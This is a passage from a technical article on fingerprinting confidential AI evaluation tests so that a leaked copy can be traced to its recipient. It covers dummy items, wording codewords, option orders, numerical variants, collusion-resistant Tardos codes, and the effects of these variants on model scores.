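Facebook limits how often a user can change addresses, so Farooqi and colleagues also tried a method that needs fewer addresses. They arranged the 1,024 apps in a grid of 32 rows and 32 columns. Each row and each column had its own address, 64 in all. The app in row 5 and column 9 received the address for row 5 through one Facebook account and the address for column 9 through a second account. If the same stranger wrote to both addresses, that app was the source.

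The grid found 9 of the 16 apps and flagged no others. It missed five because the mail didn't arrive from the same sender at both addresses, one because of a technical fault, and one because of a conflict between two apps. Needing two marks makes a miss more likely. If each address independently misses a given message 10 per cent of the time, the grid misses it 19 per cent of the time.

Two leakers cause a worse problem. Suppose the recipients at row 5, column 9 and at row 20, column 14 both leak. The developer finds the marks for rows 5 and 20 and for columns 9 and 14, and these fit four recipients:

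| | Column 9 | Column 14 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 5** | leaked | innocent |
| **Row 20** | innocent | leaked |

The developer would see the same marks if the two innocent recipients had leaked instead. There is no ambiguity if the leakers share a row or column, but two recipients chosen at random do so only about 6 per cent of the time. Farooqi and colleagues could usually tell cases apart by the sender of the email, and discarded the few messages that remained ambiguous. But leaked test questions may all be on the same web page, with nothing to show which marks arrived together.

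Adding more dimensions would further reduce the number of marks needed. With two versions at each of ten places, a developer needs only 20 marks to give 1,024 recipients different sequences of versions. Each recipient's sequence is then a codeword, which the developer can also build into the wording of the questions.

A grid makes sense for dummy items when there are hundreds of recipients and an expert has to write each item. It isn't useful for random strings, because new ones are so easy to generate. With twelve recipients, a grid of three rows and four columns would need 7 dummies, one for each row and column, instead of the 24 needed to put two unique dummies in each copy. But if only one dummy appeared on a forum, there would be three or four suspects instead of one. For a test that was very expensive to write, the 17 extra dummies are probably worth the money.

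### A register for twelve recipients

Here is an invented register for a 300-question chemistry test that a developer sends out in December 2026. Each file also has two dummy items from a set numbered D1 to D24. The table shows only the first eight digits of each identifier and hash. A real register would include them in full, along with the position of every dummy item and the address or link in each copy.

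| Copy | Recipient | Sent | Identifier | Dummies | Hash signed by recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contractor A, writers | 1 Dec | 7c1e09b4 | D1, D2 | a93f20d1 |
| 2 | Contractor A, reviewers | 1 Dec | e250f7a8 | D3, D4 | 04be7c96 |
| 3 | Contractor B | 1 Dec | 19d3c86e | D5, D6 | f7716a3e |
| 4 | Contractor C | 1 Dec | b08f4a12 | D7, D8 | 2c58e90b |
| 5 | Evaluator D, London office | 2 Dec | 5ea7712c | D9, D10 | 8d01b4f7 |
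| 6 | Evaluator D, Singapore office | 2 Dec | c3460bf9 | D11, D12 | 61fa3c28 |
| 7 | Evaluator E | 2 Dec | 0f9b2dd5 | D13, D14 | d5097e4a |
| 8 | Evaluator F | 2 Dec | 94e8a361 | D15, D16 | 3be2c81f |
| 9 | Evaluator G | 2 Dec | 2ab57c0e | D17, D18 | not yet signed |
| 10 | Partner H | 3 Dec | d7120e9f | D19, D20 | 97c4d06a |
| 11 | Partner I | 3 Dec | 681cf5b3 | D21, D22 | 1e8a5fb3 |
| 12 | Partner J, one engineer | 3 Dec | f36d48a0 | D23, D24 | b260e79c |

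The twelve recipients belong to ten organisations. Contractor A and Evaluator D each have two copies because their teams work separately. If the two teams at Contractor A shared a folder, the developer could trace a match with copy 1 or copy 2 only to the firm, not to a specific team.

Suppose D13 appears on a forum in January. The developer looks it up, retrieves the stored file for copy 7 from the archive, and checks that the file's full hash, which begins with d5097e4a, matches the signed value. The developer then knows that the text came from Evaluator E's version and can ask Evaluator E who had access.

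If D17 appears instead, the lookup leads just as clearly to copy 9. But Evaluator G never signed, so it can say it received a different file, and the developer has only its own records to dispute this. The developer should get that signature before it sends Evaluator G anything else.

If Partner J's engineer asked for the test as a spreadsheet, that would be copy 13, with a new identifier, new dummies and a new signature, because the signed hash for copy 12 would not match the converted file.

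If the forum post consists of three real questions without their tags, the register won't help identify the source unless the wording differs from copy to copy, because all twelve copies contain those questions.

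## Identifying the copy from an excerpt or a reworded text

If a leaked excerpt has lost its tags and contains no dummy item, the developer can still look for differences in the questions themselves. Copies can differ in wording, the order of the answer options, and the names and numbers in a problem.

### Choice sites and codewords

A *choice site* is a place in a text where either of two versions would serve. Take the question "Calculate the pressure in the flask after the gas has cooled to 280 K." It has at least three:

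| Site | Version 0 | Version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calculate | Find |
| 2 | the pressure in the flask | the flask's pressure |
| 3 | after | once |

A recipient with the sequence 101 gets "Find the pressure in the flask once the gas has cooled to 280 K." The sequence for the whole test is that recipient's *codeword*, and the developer keeps it in the issuing record.

Six sites with two versions each give 64 possible codewords, enough for 50 recipients. But many of those codewords would differ at only one site, so a single changed word could point to the wrong recipient. It is safer to use hundreds of sites and pick the version at each one at random, which also helps against recipients who combine their copies. With 400 sites, any two codewords differ at about 200 of them.

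To read the mark, the developer does the following:

1. Match each leaked question to the original.
2. At each site, note which version the leaked text has. If it has neither, leave the site out.
3. For each recipient, count the sites where the leaked text agrees with the codeword.
4. Rank the recipients by their counts.

The developer first matches the leaked text to the original test, because a mark read by position alone breaks easily. *Look It Up* (2026), which proposes a watermark for text written by language models, points out that inserting or deleting one word shifts every later position, so a decoder that compares fixed positions misreads the mark from there on. With the original test, the developer can instead find each marked site by the words around it.

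### Counting agreements

Oda simulated this method with 50 recipients and 400 sites. In each trial, one recipient leaked an excerpt and changed each visible site to its other version with a fixed probability. The recipient with the most agreements was the leaker in 94 per cent of trials when 40 sites were visible and the probability was 0.2. With half the document visible (200 sites), the method identified the leaker in every trial, even when the probability was 0.3. Guessing at random would have been right 2 per cent of the time.

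The expected counts explain the 94 per cent figure. An innocent recipient's codeword agrees with the leaked text at each site with probability ½, so it agrees at about 20 of the 40 sites, while the leaker's agrees at about 32. But the highest count among the 49 innocent recipients is typically about 27, and occasionally it exceeds the leaker's.

Naming the top scorer is therefore risky, and the developer may want a threshold. Suppose it accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of naming any innocent recipient. With 50 recipients, each one can then have at most a 1 in 500,000 chance of reaching the threshold by luck. The chance of at least *k* agreements in 40 is

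P(X ≥ *k*) = [C(40, *k*) + C(40, *k* + 1) + … + C(40, 40)] / 2⁴⁰,

where C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* sites out of 40. This is about 1 in 240,000 for 34 agreements and 1 in 1.4 million for 35, so the threshold has to be 35. The leaker, who averages 32, reaches it only about 16 per cent of the time.

More sites help a great deal. The same calculation gives the following chances that the leaker's copy reaches the threshold:

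| Sites changed | 40 visible (threshold 35) | 100 visible (threshold 74) | 200 visible (threshold 133) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 16% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 1% | 22% | 88% |

When 30 per cent of the 200 sites were changed, Oda's method always ranked the leaker first. The leaker would still miss this threshold about one time in eight, so ranking first is weaker evidence than it seems.

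The evidence is weaker still if the text may not have come from any of the recipients, because one recipient always ranks first. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once*, make the same criticism of earlier research on watermarks that carry a message. Most of it measured how often a decoder reads the right message from marked text, but those decoders also return a message from unmarked text. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Block-wise Codeword Embedding for Reliable Multi-bit Text Watermarking*, found very high false alarm rates in existing decoders that use error correction. Their own method detected 96.5 per cent of marked texts after 10 per cent of the words were replaced with synonyms, with a false alarm rate of 2 per cent. That is good enough to decide where to look, but the false alarm rate is still 200 times higher than 1 in 10,000.

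The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of suspects. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 65 matches out of 100, which has a probability of roughly 1 in 1,000 by chance. That might be convincing against a single suspect, but with 49 innocent recipients, the chance that at least one of their copies matches this well is about 8 per cent.

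Verbatim text needs far fewer sites because it matches the leaker's copy at every site. Meeting the 1 in 10,000 standard takes 19 sites for 50 recipients and 17 for the twelve recipients in the register above. A short excerpt may still have fewer. According to Fernandez and colleagues, older methods based on synonyms and grammar typically carry only one or two bits per sentence, so three questions of two sentences each would have 6 to 12 sites.

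### When someone rewrites the text

Oda's simulation models paraphrasing as random changes at the sites and contains no actual sentences. Oda concedes that full semantic rewriting is a stronger attack.

People and language models don't usually reword a question by swapping one listed version for the other. They might turn the question about the flask into "What is the flask's pressure at 280 K?", which removes sites 1 and 3. Site 2 is still readable, but it now reflects the rewriter's preference, which happens not to match the codeword 101.

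Losing a site weakens the match less than having the rewriter pick one of its two variants at random. If 20 of 40 sites vanish and the rest are intact, the leaker's codeword matches at 20 out of 20, which passes the threshold. If the rewriter instead picks at random at 20 sites and leaves the other 20 alone, it matches at about 30 out of 40, which doesn't. A random pick changes a site half the time, so Oda's rate of 0.3 corresponds to random picks at 60 per cent of the sites. If the rewriter picks at random at every site, the leaker's codeword matches no better than anyone else's.

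Rewording the text makes the leaker harder to identify, but it doesn't make a false accusation more likely. An innocent recipient's codeword is random and independent of the leaked text, so it matches the text at about half the sites however the text is reworded. This holds only if the developer reads the sites without looking at the codewords. Otherwise, the developer could read unclear sites in favour of a match with a recipient they already suspect.

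Experiments with real rewriting are mostly discouraging. Gloaguen and colleagues tested seven watermarks, including their own, that each hid 32 bits in a passage of 250 to 350 tokens. After GPT-5 mini paraphrased the passages, the decoders got between 49.8 and 50.9 per cent of the bits right, no better than guessing. Replacing 10 per cent of the words with synonyms reduced accuracy to between 51 and 71 per cent.

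These watermarks are more fragile than choice sites in one respect. A language model adds them as it writes, and the mark in each word depends on the words just before it, so changing one word also makes the marks in the next few words unreadable. A developer who compares a leak with the original loses only the choice sites that were changed. The results are therefore probably too pessimistic for choice sites after light editing, but probably about right after a complete rewrite, because neither kind of mark can survive if none of the wording does.

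*HiMark* (2026) reports a better result. Its watermark kept 90 per cent of its bits after DIPPER, a language model built for paraphrasing, rewrote 300-token passages, while three rival settings kept 50 to 53 per cent. The standard for 50 recipients is 29 agreements out of 32 bits. With 90 per cent of bits kept, a recipient's mark would meet that standard about 60 per cent of the time if the errors were independent. This method is worth testing against a newer general-purpose model, such as GPT-5 mini, before anyone relies on it.

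A developer could use such a watermark by having a language model rephrase the whole test once for each recipient. Fernandez and colleagues found that this kind of rephrasing works well on books and encyclopedia articles but badly on code, where small changes break the program. With an 8-billion-parameter model at the setting that varied its output most, 71 per cent of the programs still worked, and the mark was detectable in only 29 per cent of those. A 70-billion-parameter model kept 90 per cent of the programs working but left no detectable marks.

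A small change matters more in a test question, as in code, than in a novel. In a passage from *A Christmas Carol* that Fernandez and colleagues present as a success, the model left the crumb of cheese out of Scrooge's list of foods. That omission makes little difference to the story, but leaving a reagent out of a chemistry question would change the answer. An expert would therefore have to check every copy reworded this way, whereas with choice sites the expert can check each pair of versions once.

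The alternative is to put the mark in something that a rewriter has to keep. *SemTrace* (2026) puts it in the choice of facts in a document instead of the wording. Test questions have other places where a mark can go.

### The order of the answer options

Four answer options can appear in 24 orders, so a multiple-choice question can carry about 4.6 bits (log₂ 24). That is as much as four or five choice sites, and no one has to write alternative wording. The order also survives paraphrasing if the rewriter works through the options one by one.

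Short excerpts are much easier to trace when the order of the answer options varies between copies. Five questions with four options each have 24⁵, or about 8 million, combinations of option orders. If the orders are intact, the chance that any of the 49 other copies matches all five is about 6 in a million. For the twelve-recipient register, three questions can be enough when combined with wording. Three sets of options have 13,824 possible orders and six choice sites have 64 possible wordings, which makes 884,736 combinations. The chance that any of the 11 other copies matches everything is about 1 in 80,000.

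Reordering the answer options doesn't suit every question. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026) reports options such as "all of the above", which usually have to come last, in 78 of 1,140 questions sampled from MMLU. Numerical options normally go from smallest to largest, so an unusual order would look suspicious. The developer also needs a separate answer key for each copy, unless it keeps the correct answer in the same position and rearranges only the three wrong ones. That leaves six possible orders, or 2.6 bits, per question.

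Anyone can destroy the option order without understanding the questions. A short script can shuffle or alphabetize the options throughout the file, or someone can publish the questions with only the correct answers. A careful leaker will take one of these steps, but a contractor who pastes a few questions into a chatbot probably won't.

The developer should give a matching option order more weight than a matching word. Suppose a mark has *m* equally likely versions and survives with probability *q*. An agreement is *qm* times as likely if the text came from that recipient's copy as by chance. With *q* = 0.8, that is 1.6 times for a choice site with two versions and 19.2 times for the order of four options, which has 24. A disagreement is (1 − *q*)*m*/(*m* − 1) times as likely, which is 0.4 for the choice site and about 0.21 for the options. The developer can multiply these ratios across marks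 only if the marks survive independently. Someone who shuffles the options in one question has probably shuffled them all, so ten disagreements about order may be only one piece of evidence.

### Names and numbers

Many problems work equally well with different details. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) turns school mathematics questions into templates with blanks for names, objects and numbers, plus a formula for the answer. In one template, a large sea animal has several remoras (fish that cling to bigger ones) attached to it, and the question is what percentage of the animal's length they add up to. One recipient could get a 10-foot shark with two 6-inch remoras (the answer is 10 per cent), and another a 40-foot whale with three 8-inch remoras (5 per cent).

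The template has ten names and three animals, which make 30 combinations that don't affect the answer. A rewriter can easily remove these details, for example by replacing "Benny" with "a diver", without losing anything. The letters in an equation are just as easy to rename with find-and-replace.

Numbers are much harder to remove. A language model can rewrite every sentence of the shark problem, but it has to keep the 10-foot shark and the two 6-inch remoras or the answer key will be wrong. Converting the lengths to metres doesn't hide which copy it was, because the developer can convert them back and the answer is still 10 per cent. If each problem has 16 possible sets of numbers, five problems have about a million combinations, which is enough for 50 recipients.

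The answer alone carries less information. In the shark template, it can take only five values (about 2.3 bits), however many combinations of lengths there are. A developer who expects answer keys to leak without the questions should choose numbers that give each recipient a different answer.

To remove a numerical mark, the leaker has to choose new numbers and solve the problem again. Current AI models can do this easily for school mathematics. It is riskier for problems that models often get wrong, because the leaked test could then contain wrong answers. But a leaker who has worked solutions can follow the same steps with new numbers, so the developer should send worked solutions only to recipients who need them. Numerical marks don't work for questions of fact, such as the boiling point of ethanol, because the numbers are fixed.

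### Rows of a table

Some tests ask a model to analyse a large table, and the developer can mark the table as well. *NCorr-FP* does this by changing some of the values:

1. A secret key and the row's identifier determine whether to mark the row, which column to change, and which bit of the recipient's fingerprint to store there.
2. The program finds similar rows and replaces the value with one that occurs among them. Whether it picks a common value or a rarer one depends on the bit.
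3. To read the fingerprint, the developer finds the same places with the key, reads a bit from each, and takes a majority vote for each position.

The researchers tested it on a census table of 32,560 rows. With a 128-bit fingerprint and about half the rows marked, the table held around 127 copies of each bit. The developer could recover the whole fingerprint even with 80 per cent of the rows deleted. Other recipients' fingerprints matched it at about 50 per cent of positions, or about 75 per cent with a collusion-resistant code. A 75 per cent match can therefore be no evidence at all with the collusion-resistant code, even though it can be strong evidence with the other.

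The method needs many rows. A table of 300 rows would hold only about one copy of each bit, too few for a majority vote. The developer also needs the row identifiers to find the marks, so a leaker could disable the method by deleting or renumbering the identifiers, unless the developer can match the rows to the original in another way.

Oda tested a simpler method on 2,000 location records, moving each point by a random distance of about 55 metres. Forty leaked rows were enough to identify the recipient 97 per cent of the time, even after the leaker had added random errors twice as large. When a table is part of an evaluation, changing it can also change the correct answers, so the developer should calculate a separate answer key from each recipient's table.

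### How the variants affect scores

Recipients who test the same model should get the same score, apart from chance. If their questions differ, one recipient may have an easier test than another.

Changes of wording seem to be the safest. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, tested paraphrases of 275 problems. Scores changed by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for nine of eleven models, and no change was statistically significant. A difference of a few percentage points is still possible, but choice sites alter much less of the text than a full paraphrase.

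The order of the options strongly affects individual answers but has little effect on the total score. Hanna and Feng asked four models the same MMLU questions with the options rotated through every position. Across rotations, GPT-4.1 mini changed its answer on 20 per cent of the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 23 per cent, and Llama-3.1-8B on 55 per cent. On ARC-Challenge, a set of easier science questions, the figures were 6, 8 and 30 per cent. These are small models, and the strongest models of late 2026 may be more consistent.

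Most of these changes cancel out. *Repair Before Reinforce* (2026) found that shuffling the options changed each model's average accuracy by less than one percentage point. In *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025), accuracy on the original questions changed by 0.32 points for one model and 0.64 for another.

They don't cancel out perfectly, though. Suppose a model's answers to 60 of 300 questions depend on the order, and it gets each of those 60 right in half of the orders. The standard deviation of its score is then √(60 × ¼), or about 3.9 questions (1.3 percentage points). Two recipients with different orders would typically get scores about 1.8 points apart. This estimate is probably too high, because some of those answers will change from one wrong option to another. But *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision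 Models* (2026) found that the effect grows with the number of options and accumulates over tasks with several steps.

The test software can avoid most of this by reshuffling the options each time it puts a question to the model. The file still carries the mark, but the model receives the options in a random order unrelated to the recipient. Repeating the test a few times averages out the remaining differences. The drawback is that questions leaked from the model's logs will have the random order instead of the marked one.

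Changing the numbers in test questions causes more trouble. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues made 20 variants of each of 100 school mathematics problems in 15 languages for *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026). Models scored 3.14 percentage points lower on the variants than on the originals. The drop was 1.7 points in English, with a confidence interval that included zero, and 5.5 points in Russian.

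*VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) reports larger drops on problems from an American mathematics competition. Averaged over up to five variants of each problem, the score of Qwen2.5-MATH-7B fell from 36.9 to 22.7 and that of the stronger DAPO-Qwen-32B from 92.3 to 85.7. Another small model, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, lost only about two points. Scores fell much further under a stricter measure that requires a model to solve every variant, but the average is the relevant figure here because a recipient sees only one variant of each problem.

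Even the average probably overstates the problem for a confidential test, because the original problems in both studies are public and models may have memorised them. If every recipient gets a new variant, there is no familiar original, and the developer only needs to know how much the variants differ from one another.

Two recipients with different variants of a 300-question test would typically get scores about 2 points apart for the same model, by a rough estimate from Enevoldsen and colleagues' figures. A model's score on their 100 problems had a standard error of 2.29 points, and differences between problems accounted for 93 per cent of the variance. The remaining 7 per cent is small because they averaged over 20 variants of each problem. With one variant each, that part of the variance would be 20 times larger, and would alone give a standard error of about 2.7 points for 100 problems,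 or 1.6 for 300. Some of the difference between recipients could appear even with identical questions, if the model's answers vary from run to run.

How much a change affects scores depends heavily on what the developer alters. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, made variants of 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a very hard university competition. Renaming the variables lowered the scores of 18 models by a median of about 2 points, though clear descriptive names had almost no effect. Changing the mathematical setting while keeping the same plan of proof lowered scores by about 10 points. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 78.4 to 63.5 per cent and OpenAI's o3 from 51.5 to 38.6. In one of these variants, a buoy made of two cones became a single cone, which led to a cubic equation instead of a simple ratio. Changes like that are unsuitable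 as marks because they can make the problem harder.

A new number can have the same effect by accident. *EngTrace* warns that changing the values can move a problem into a different physical regime, with a different governing equation. For example, the pH of a 10⁻³ molar solution of hydrochloric acid is 3, which a student can read off the exponent. At 10⁻⁸ molar, the same shortcut gives a pH of 8, which would make the acid alkaline. The correct answer is just under 7 because the water supplies most of the hydrogen ions, so a recipient with this version has a much harder question.

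An expert can prevent this by setting a safe range for each number, and the developer can run several models on all the variants and discard any that are unusually hard or easy. The developer can also leave the numbers the same in most of the test. If the numbers differ in only 60 of 300 questions, recipients can compare scores on the other 240. But an excerpt would then need about 25 questions to include five with numerical marks. Choice sites and option orders in all 300 questions would help to trace shorter excerpts, unless someone had both rewritten the text and shuffled the options.

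## Recipients who combine their copies

A recipient with one copy of a test can't tell which of its words are marks, but two recipients can find out in seconds by running their files through an ordinary comparison program. The copies are otherwise identical, so every difference the program lists is a mark.

Suppose Contractor B and Contractor C from the register compare copies 3 and 4. The headers and question tags differ, and four questions (D5 to D8) appear in only one of the files. The contractors delete all of these and still have the whole test, without any of the identifiers or dummy items that could identify them.

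Collusion can happen within a single firm. Contractor A has one copy for its writers and another for its reviewers, and an employee who can open both can make the same comparison. Laarhoven and de Weger (2011), in *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes*, therefore count anyone who holds several copies as several recipients. A developer can reduce this risk by using the same wording in every copy that goes to one firm and varying only the random strings. The developer could then use the wording to trace a leak to the firm, but not to the team.

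Dummy items are more likely to survive a comparison of copies if each one goes to several recipients. Suppose the developer tosses a coin for each of the 24 dummies in each of the twelve copies to decide whether to include it. Any two recipients then have about six dummies in common, and comparing their copies won't reveal those. An innocent recipient has the same six about one time in 64, so about 85 per cent of the time B and C would be the only recipients with all six. However, each copy would contain about twelve dummies instead of two, and the recipient would have to run them all.

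### The marking assumption

The shared dummies survive because the colluders can't see that they are marks. Boneh and Shaw's *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data* studies how to assign codewords when recipients compare copies. It assumes that colluders can change a mark only where their copies differ, and this *marking assumption* has become standard. For example, if both copies have "Calculate" at a choice site, the colluders have no reason to think that other recipients got "Find", so "Calculate" stays in the leaked text.

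Take two colluders with random codewords and two versions at each site. Their copies agree at about half the sites. Where the copies differ, suppose they pick a version at random:

| Sites | Share of all sites | Matches B | Matches C | Matches an innocent recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies agree | 50% | always | always | half the time |
| Copies differ, text from B | 25% | always | never | half the time |
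| Copies differ, text from C | 25% | never | always | half the time |
| **Total** | 100% | **75%** | **75%** | **50%** |

The colluders can't lower both of their totals by changing which sites they take from each copy, because taking fewer from B's means taking more from C's. Cutting or rewording every site where the copies differ is worse for them, because the developer leaves out sites that have neither version and the text matches both colluders at every remaining site. If 20 of 40 sites remain, the chance that any of 48 innocent recipients also matches all 20 is about 1 in 22,000.

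Oda simulated the random splice with 50 recipients. A colluder had the most agreements in 96.8 per cent of trials with 40 visible sites, and in every trial with 100 or more. With 40 sites, each colluder averages 30 agreements, but the higher of the two counts averages about 32 because a random splice rarely takes the same number of sites from each copy. The highest count among the 48 innocent recipients is typically about 27. With 100 sites, the higher colluder count is about 78 and the highest innocent count is about 61.

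Ranking first is again weaker evidence than passing a threshold. If the developer accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of naming any innocent recipient, at least one colluder passes the threshold only about 9 per cent of the time with 40 sites, but 92 per cent with 100. With 200 sites, the threshold is 133. However the colluders splice their copies, at least one of them must reach it unless the copies agree at fewer than 65 sites, and the chance of that is less than one in a million. The developer may still learn only one name, since the colluders can publish one copy unchanged.

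### A third colluder

Counting agreements fails if three colluders publish the version that only one of them has wherever their copies differ. Each site has two versions. All three colluders have the same version at a quarter of the sites, and there the published text matches all three. At the other three-quarters, it matches each colluder a third of the time. Each colluder therefore matches at ¼ + ¾ × ⅓ = ½ of the sites, the same as an innocent recipient.

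The developer could check recipients in groups of three, because wherever the three colluders' copies agree, the leaked text has to match them. But 50 recipients form 19,600 such groups, and if the colluders publish the version that most of their copies share at each point, a group of two colluders and one innocent recipient fits the leaked text just as well.

Boneh and Shaw devised codewords that work against any number of colluders, but *NCorr-FP* dismisses them as impractically long. Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, reduced the length to roughly its square root. The main idea is to make one version rarer than the other, by a different amount at each position. For *c* colluders and a probability ε of accusing any particular innocent recipient, the construction goes as follows:

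1. Use 100*c*²⌈ln(1/ε)⌉ positions, where the brackets mean rounding up.
2. For each position, draw a secret probability *p* between 1/(300*c*) and 1 − 1/(300*c*), with density proportional to 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)). Most values fall near one end or the other.
3. At each position, give each recipient version 1 with probability *p* and version 0 otherwise.
4. When a text leaks, look at the positions where it has version 1. Add √((1 − *p*)/*p*) to the score of each recipient who has version 1 there, and subtract √(*p*/(1 − *p*)) from the score of each recipient who has version 0.
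5. Accuse everyone whose total exceeds 20*c*⌈ln(1/ε)⌉.

For example, if *p* is 0.02 at a position and the leaked text has the rare version there, a recipient whose copy also has it gains 7 points, and any other recipient loses 1/7 of a point. An innocent recipient has a 2 per cent chance of gaining 7 points and a 98 per cent chance of losing 1/7, so the average change is zero.

The three colluders' trick now works against them. At this position all three usually have the common version, so they can't change it. If one of them has the rare version and they publish it, that colluder gains 7 points and the other two lose only 2/7 between them. The trick still helps them where *p* is near ½, but they don't know *p*, so they can't limit the trick to those positions. Tardos's proof is about the colluders' combined score. If that score exceeds *c* times the threshold, at least one of them must be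 above the threshold.

### How much a test can hold

With 50 recipients, a 1 in 10,000 chance of accusing anyone innocent gives an ε of two in a million for each recipient. ln(1/ε) is then 13.1, which rounds up to 14, so guarding against two colluders requires 100 × 2² × 14 = 5,600 positions.

That is too many for most tests. Fernandez and colleagues say that older methods of marking text hold one or two bits per sentence. At that rate, a test of 1,000 two-sentence questions has room for 2,000 to 4,000 positions, and the 300-question chemistry test has room for 600 to 1,200. Packing several positions into the order of the answer options doesn't solve the problem, because colluders who see two different orders can replace the whole order, including positions where their codewords agree.

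Tardos chose very conservative constants. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues showed in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* that the factor of 100 can fall to about 4π², or 39.5, for large groups. Tardos had tied the chance of missing every colluder to the chance of accusing an innocent recipient, which made misses needlessly rare for large groups. Film distributors can tolerate misses because they can collect evidence from several leaked films, but a developer may see only one leak and so has less reason to tolerate a miss.

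The original score also ignores positions where the leaked text has version 0. Laarhoven and de Weger used a later score that counts both versions, and proved that a factor of 23.79 is enough for any group of two or more. The sufficient factor approaches 4.93 as the group grows.

*An improvement of discrete Tardos fingerprinting codes* (Nuida, Fujitsu and colleagues, 2009) shortened the codes further by drawing *p* from a few fixed values and naming only the recipient with the highest score. For two colluders, the only value is ½, so each agreement scores +1 and each disagreement −1. This is equivalent to counting agreements, as in Oda's simulation.

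The three sets of formulas give these lengths for 50 recipients and a 1 in 10,000 chance of naming anyone innocent:

| Colluders | Tardos | Laarhoven and de Weger | Nuida and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,600 | 1,250 | 172 |
| 3 | 12,600 | 2,810 | 600 |
| 4 | 22,400 | 5,000 | 990 |
| 6 | 50,400 | 11,200 | 2,500 |
| 8 | 89,600 | 20,000 | 4,600 |

The last column assumes that the leak came from a recipient, because the method always returns a name. On that assumption, the chemistry test could resist three colluders and perhaps four, and a 1,000-question test could resist four and perhaps six. These figures are for a leak of the whole test. A tenth of the 1,000-question test would have only 200 to 400 positions, enough to resist two colluders.

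Tardos also proved that the code length must grow with the square of the group size, so a better code can't avoid this growth. A developer therefore has to decide in advance how large a group to plan for, and planning for a larger one makes a lone leaker harder to trace. With the values of *p* that Nuida and colleagues use for three or four colluders (0.21 and 0.79), any two codewords agree at two-thirds of the positions instead of half. A verbatim excerpt from one copy then needs 33 sites to meet the 1 in 10,000 standard, up from 19.

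With Tardos's distribution, two recipients' codewords agree at about three-quarters of the positions, which is why innocent recipients' fingerprints matched at 75 per cent in *NCorr-FP*'s tests with Tardos's collusion-resistant code. *NCorr-FP* reports detecting collusion by up to a quarter of all recipients, but a table with tens of thousands of rows has far more room for marks than a list of questions.

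### Marking text as a model writes it

A company that runs a chatbot has a similar problem when several users combine its answers into one document. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) proves that a watermark can trace such a document to at least one of those users.

Their scheme gives each user a collusion-resistant codeword and uses two secret keys for each position in the codeword, one for 0 and one for 1. As the model writes, the software picks a random position for each block of text and watermarks the block with the key for the user's bit at that position. To trace a document, the company tests it with every key. This recovers a codeword with some gaps, and the company then looks for users whose codewords could have produced it.

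Cohen and colleagues show that if enough blocks survive, the company will name at least one colluder and no innocent recipient, with a negligible chance of error. This holds even if the colluders adapt their prompts to earlier answers, rearrange the blocks, add their own text, and edit each block as much as the underlying watermark can tolerate. The number of blocks required grows slightly faster than the square of the number of colluders. The result gives only this growth rate, and the underlying code has very large constants, so it doesn't establish that a document of ordinary length would contain enough blocks.

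The proof also requires an undetectable watermark, meaning that nobody without the key can distinguish marked text from the model's normal output. Otherwise, colluders might identify blocks that encode the same position of the codeword and publish only those, which would reveal only one bit of it. Without undetectability, the guarantee covers only documents that include nearly all the text the colluders got from the model. Most existing watermarks do not meet this definition of undetectability.

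A developer has much less freedom to watermark a finished test than a company has to watermark its chatbot's answers. Chatbot users generally get different answers, so they have no matching copies to compare line by line. The model can also choose among many wordings, and the watermark depends on that choice. Cohen and colleagues point out that a model asked to recite the Gettysburg Address can't mark its answer, because only one wording is correct. A chemistry question allows more variation, but it has to keep its quantities, conditions and technical terms. Even if a model rewrote the test for each recipient, short, exact questions would leave little room for the watermark.

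### When colluders change what they can't see

The marking assumption is easy to break in text. Colluders who see "Calculate" in one copy and "Find" in the other a dozen times can guess that these words are also marks elsewhere, and swap them at random throughout the file, including at sites where their copies agree. Using each pair of variants only once or twice would make the guess harder.

Nuida and colleagues' code for two colluders still works if the pair also change up to 0.5 per cent of the positions without being able to see them. For a million recipients and a 1 in 1,000 chance of error, this tolerance raises the code's length from 253 to 273 positions.

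Rewording changes far more than 0.5 per cent. Suppose two colluders splice their copies at random and a paraphrase then switches 20 per cent of the sites to the other version. Each colluder now matches about 65 per cent of the sites instead of 75. With 200 visible sites, the chance that at least one colluder reaches the threshold of 133 is only about 60 per cent, compared with over 99.9 per cent for a lone leaker who paraphrased as much. With 400 sites, the chance for the colluders rises to about 99 per cent. No number of sites will help against a complete rewrite, whether by colluders or a lone leaker.

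Numbers survive rewriting, but recipients can easily find them by comparing copies. If 60 problems in a test each have 16 possible sets of numbers, two copies will agree on only about four of the 60. Škorić and colleagues distinguish colluders who only mix and match the versions they have from colluders who can insert others. The distinction doesn't matter with two versions per problem, but it matters a great deal with 16. Two colluders who mix and match are easy to trace, because each of their copies will match the leaked one on about 32 of the 60 problems, while an innocent recipient's copy will match on only about four. But colluders who see different numbers in 56 problems will probably suspect the other four too. If they replace the numbers in all 60, they also remove the marks that their copies had in common.

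## Finding the mark in a model trained on the data

Suppose no leaked text turns up, but another company's new model does suspiciously well on the chemistry test. If someone trained the model on one recipient's copy, the training data probably included that copy's marks. Some models reproduce a planted string outright, as several do with the one in BIG-bench. Even if a model never reproduces a mark, training on it can slightly change the probabilities the model assigns to text.

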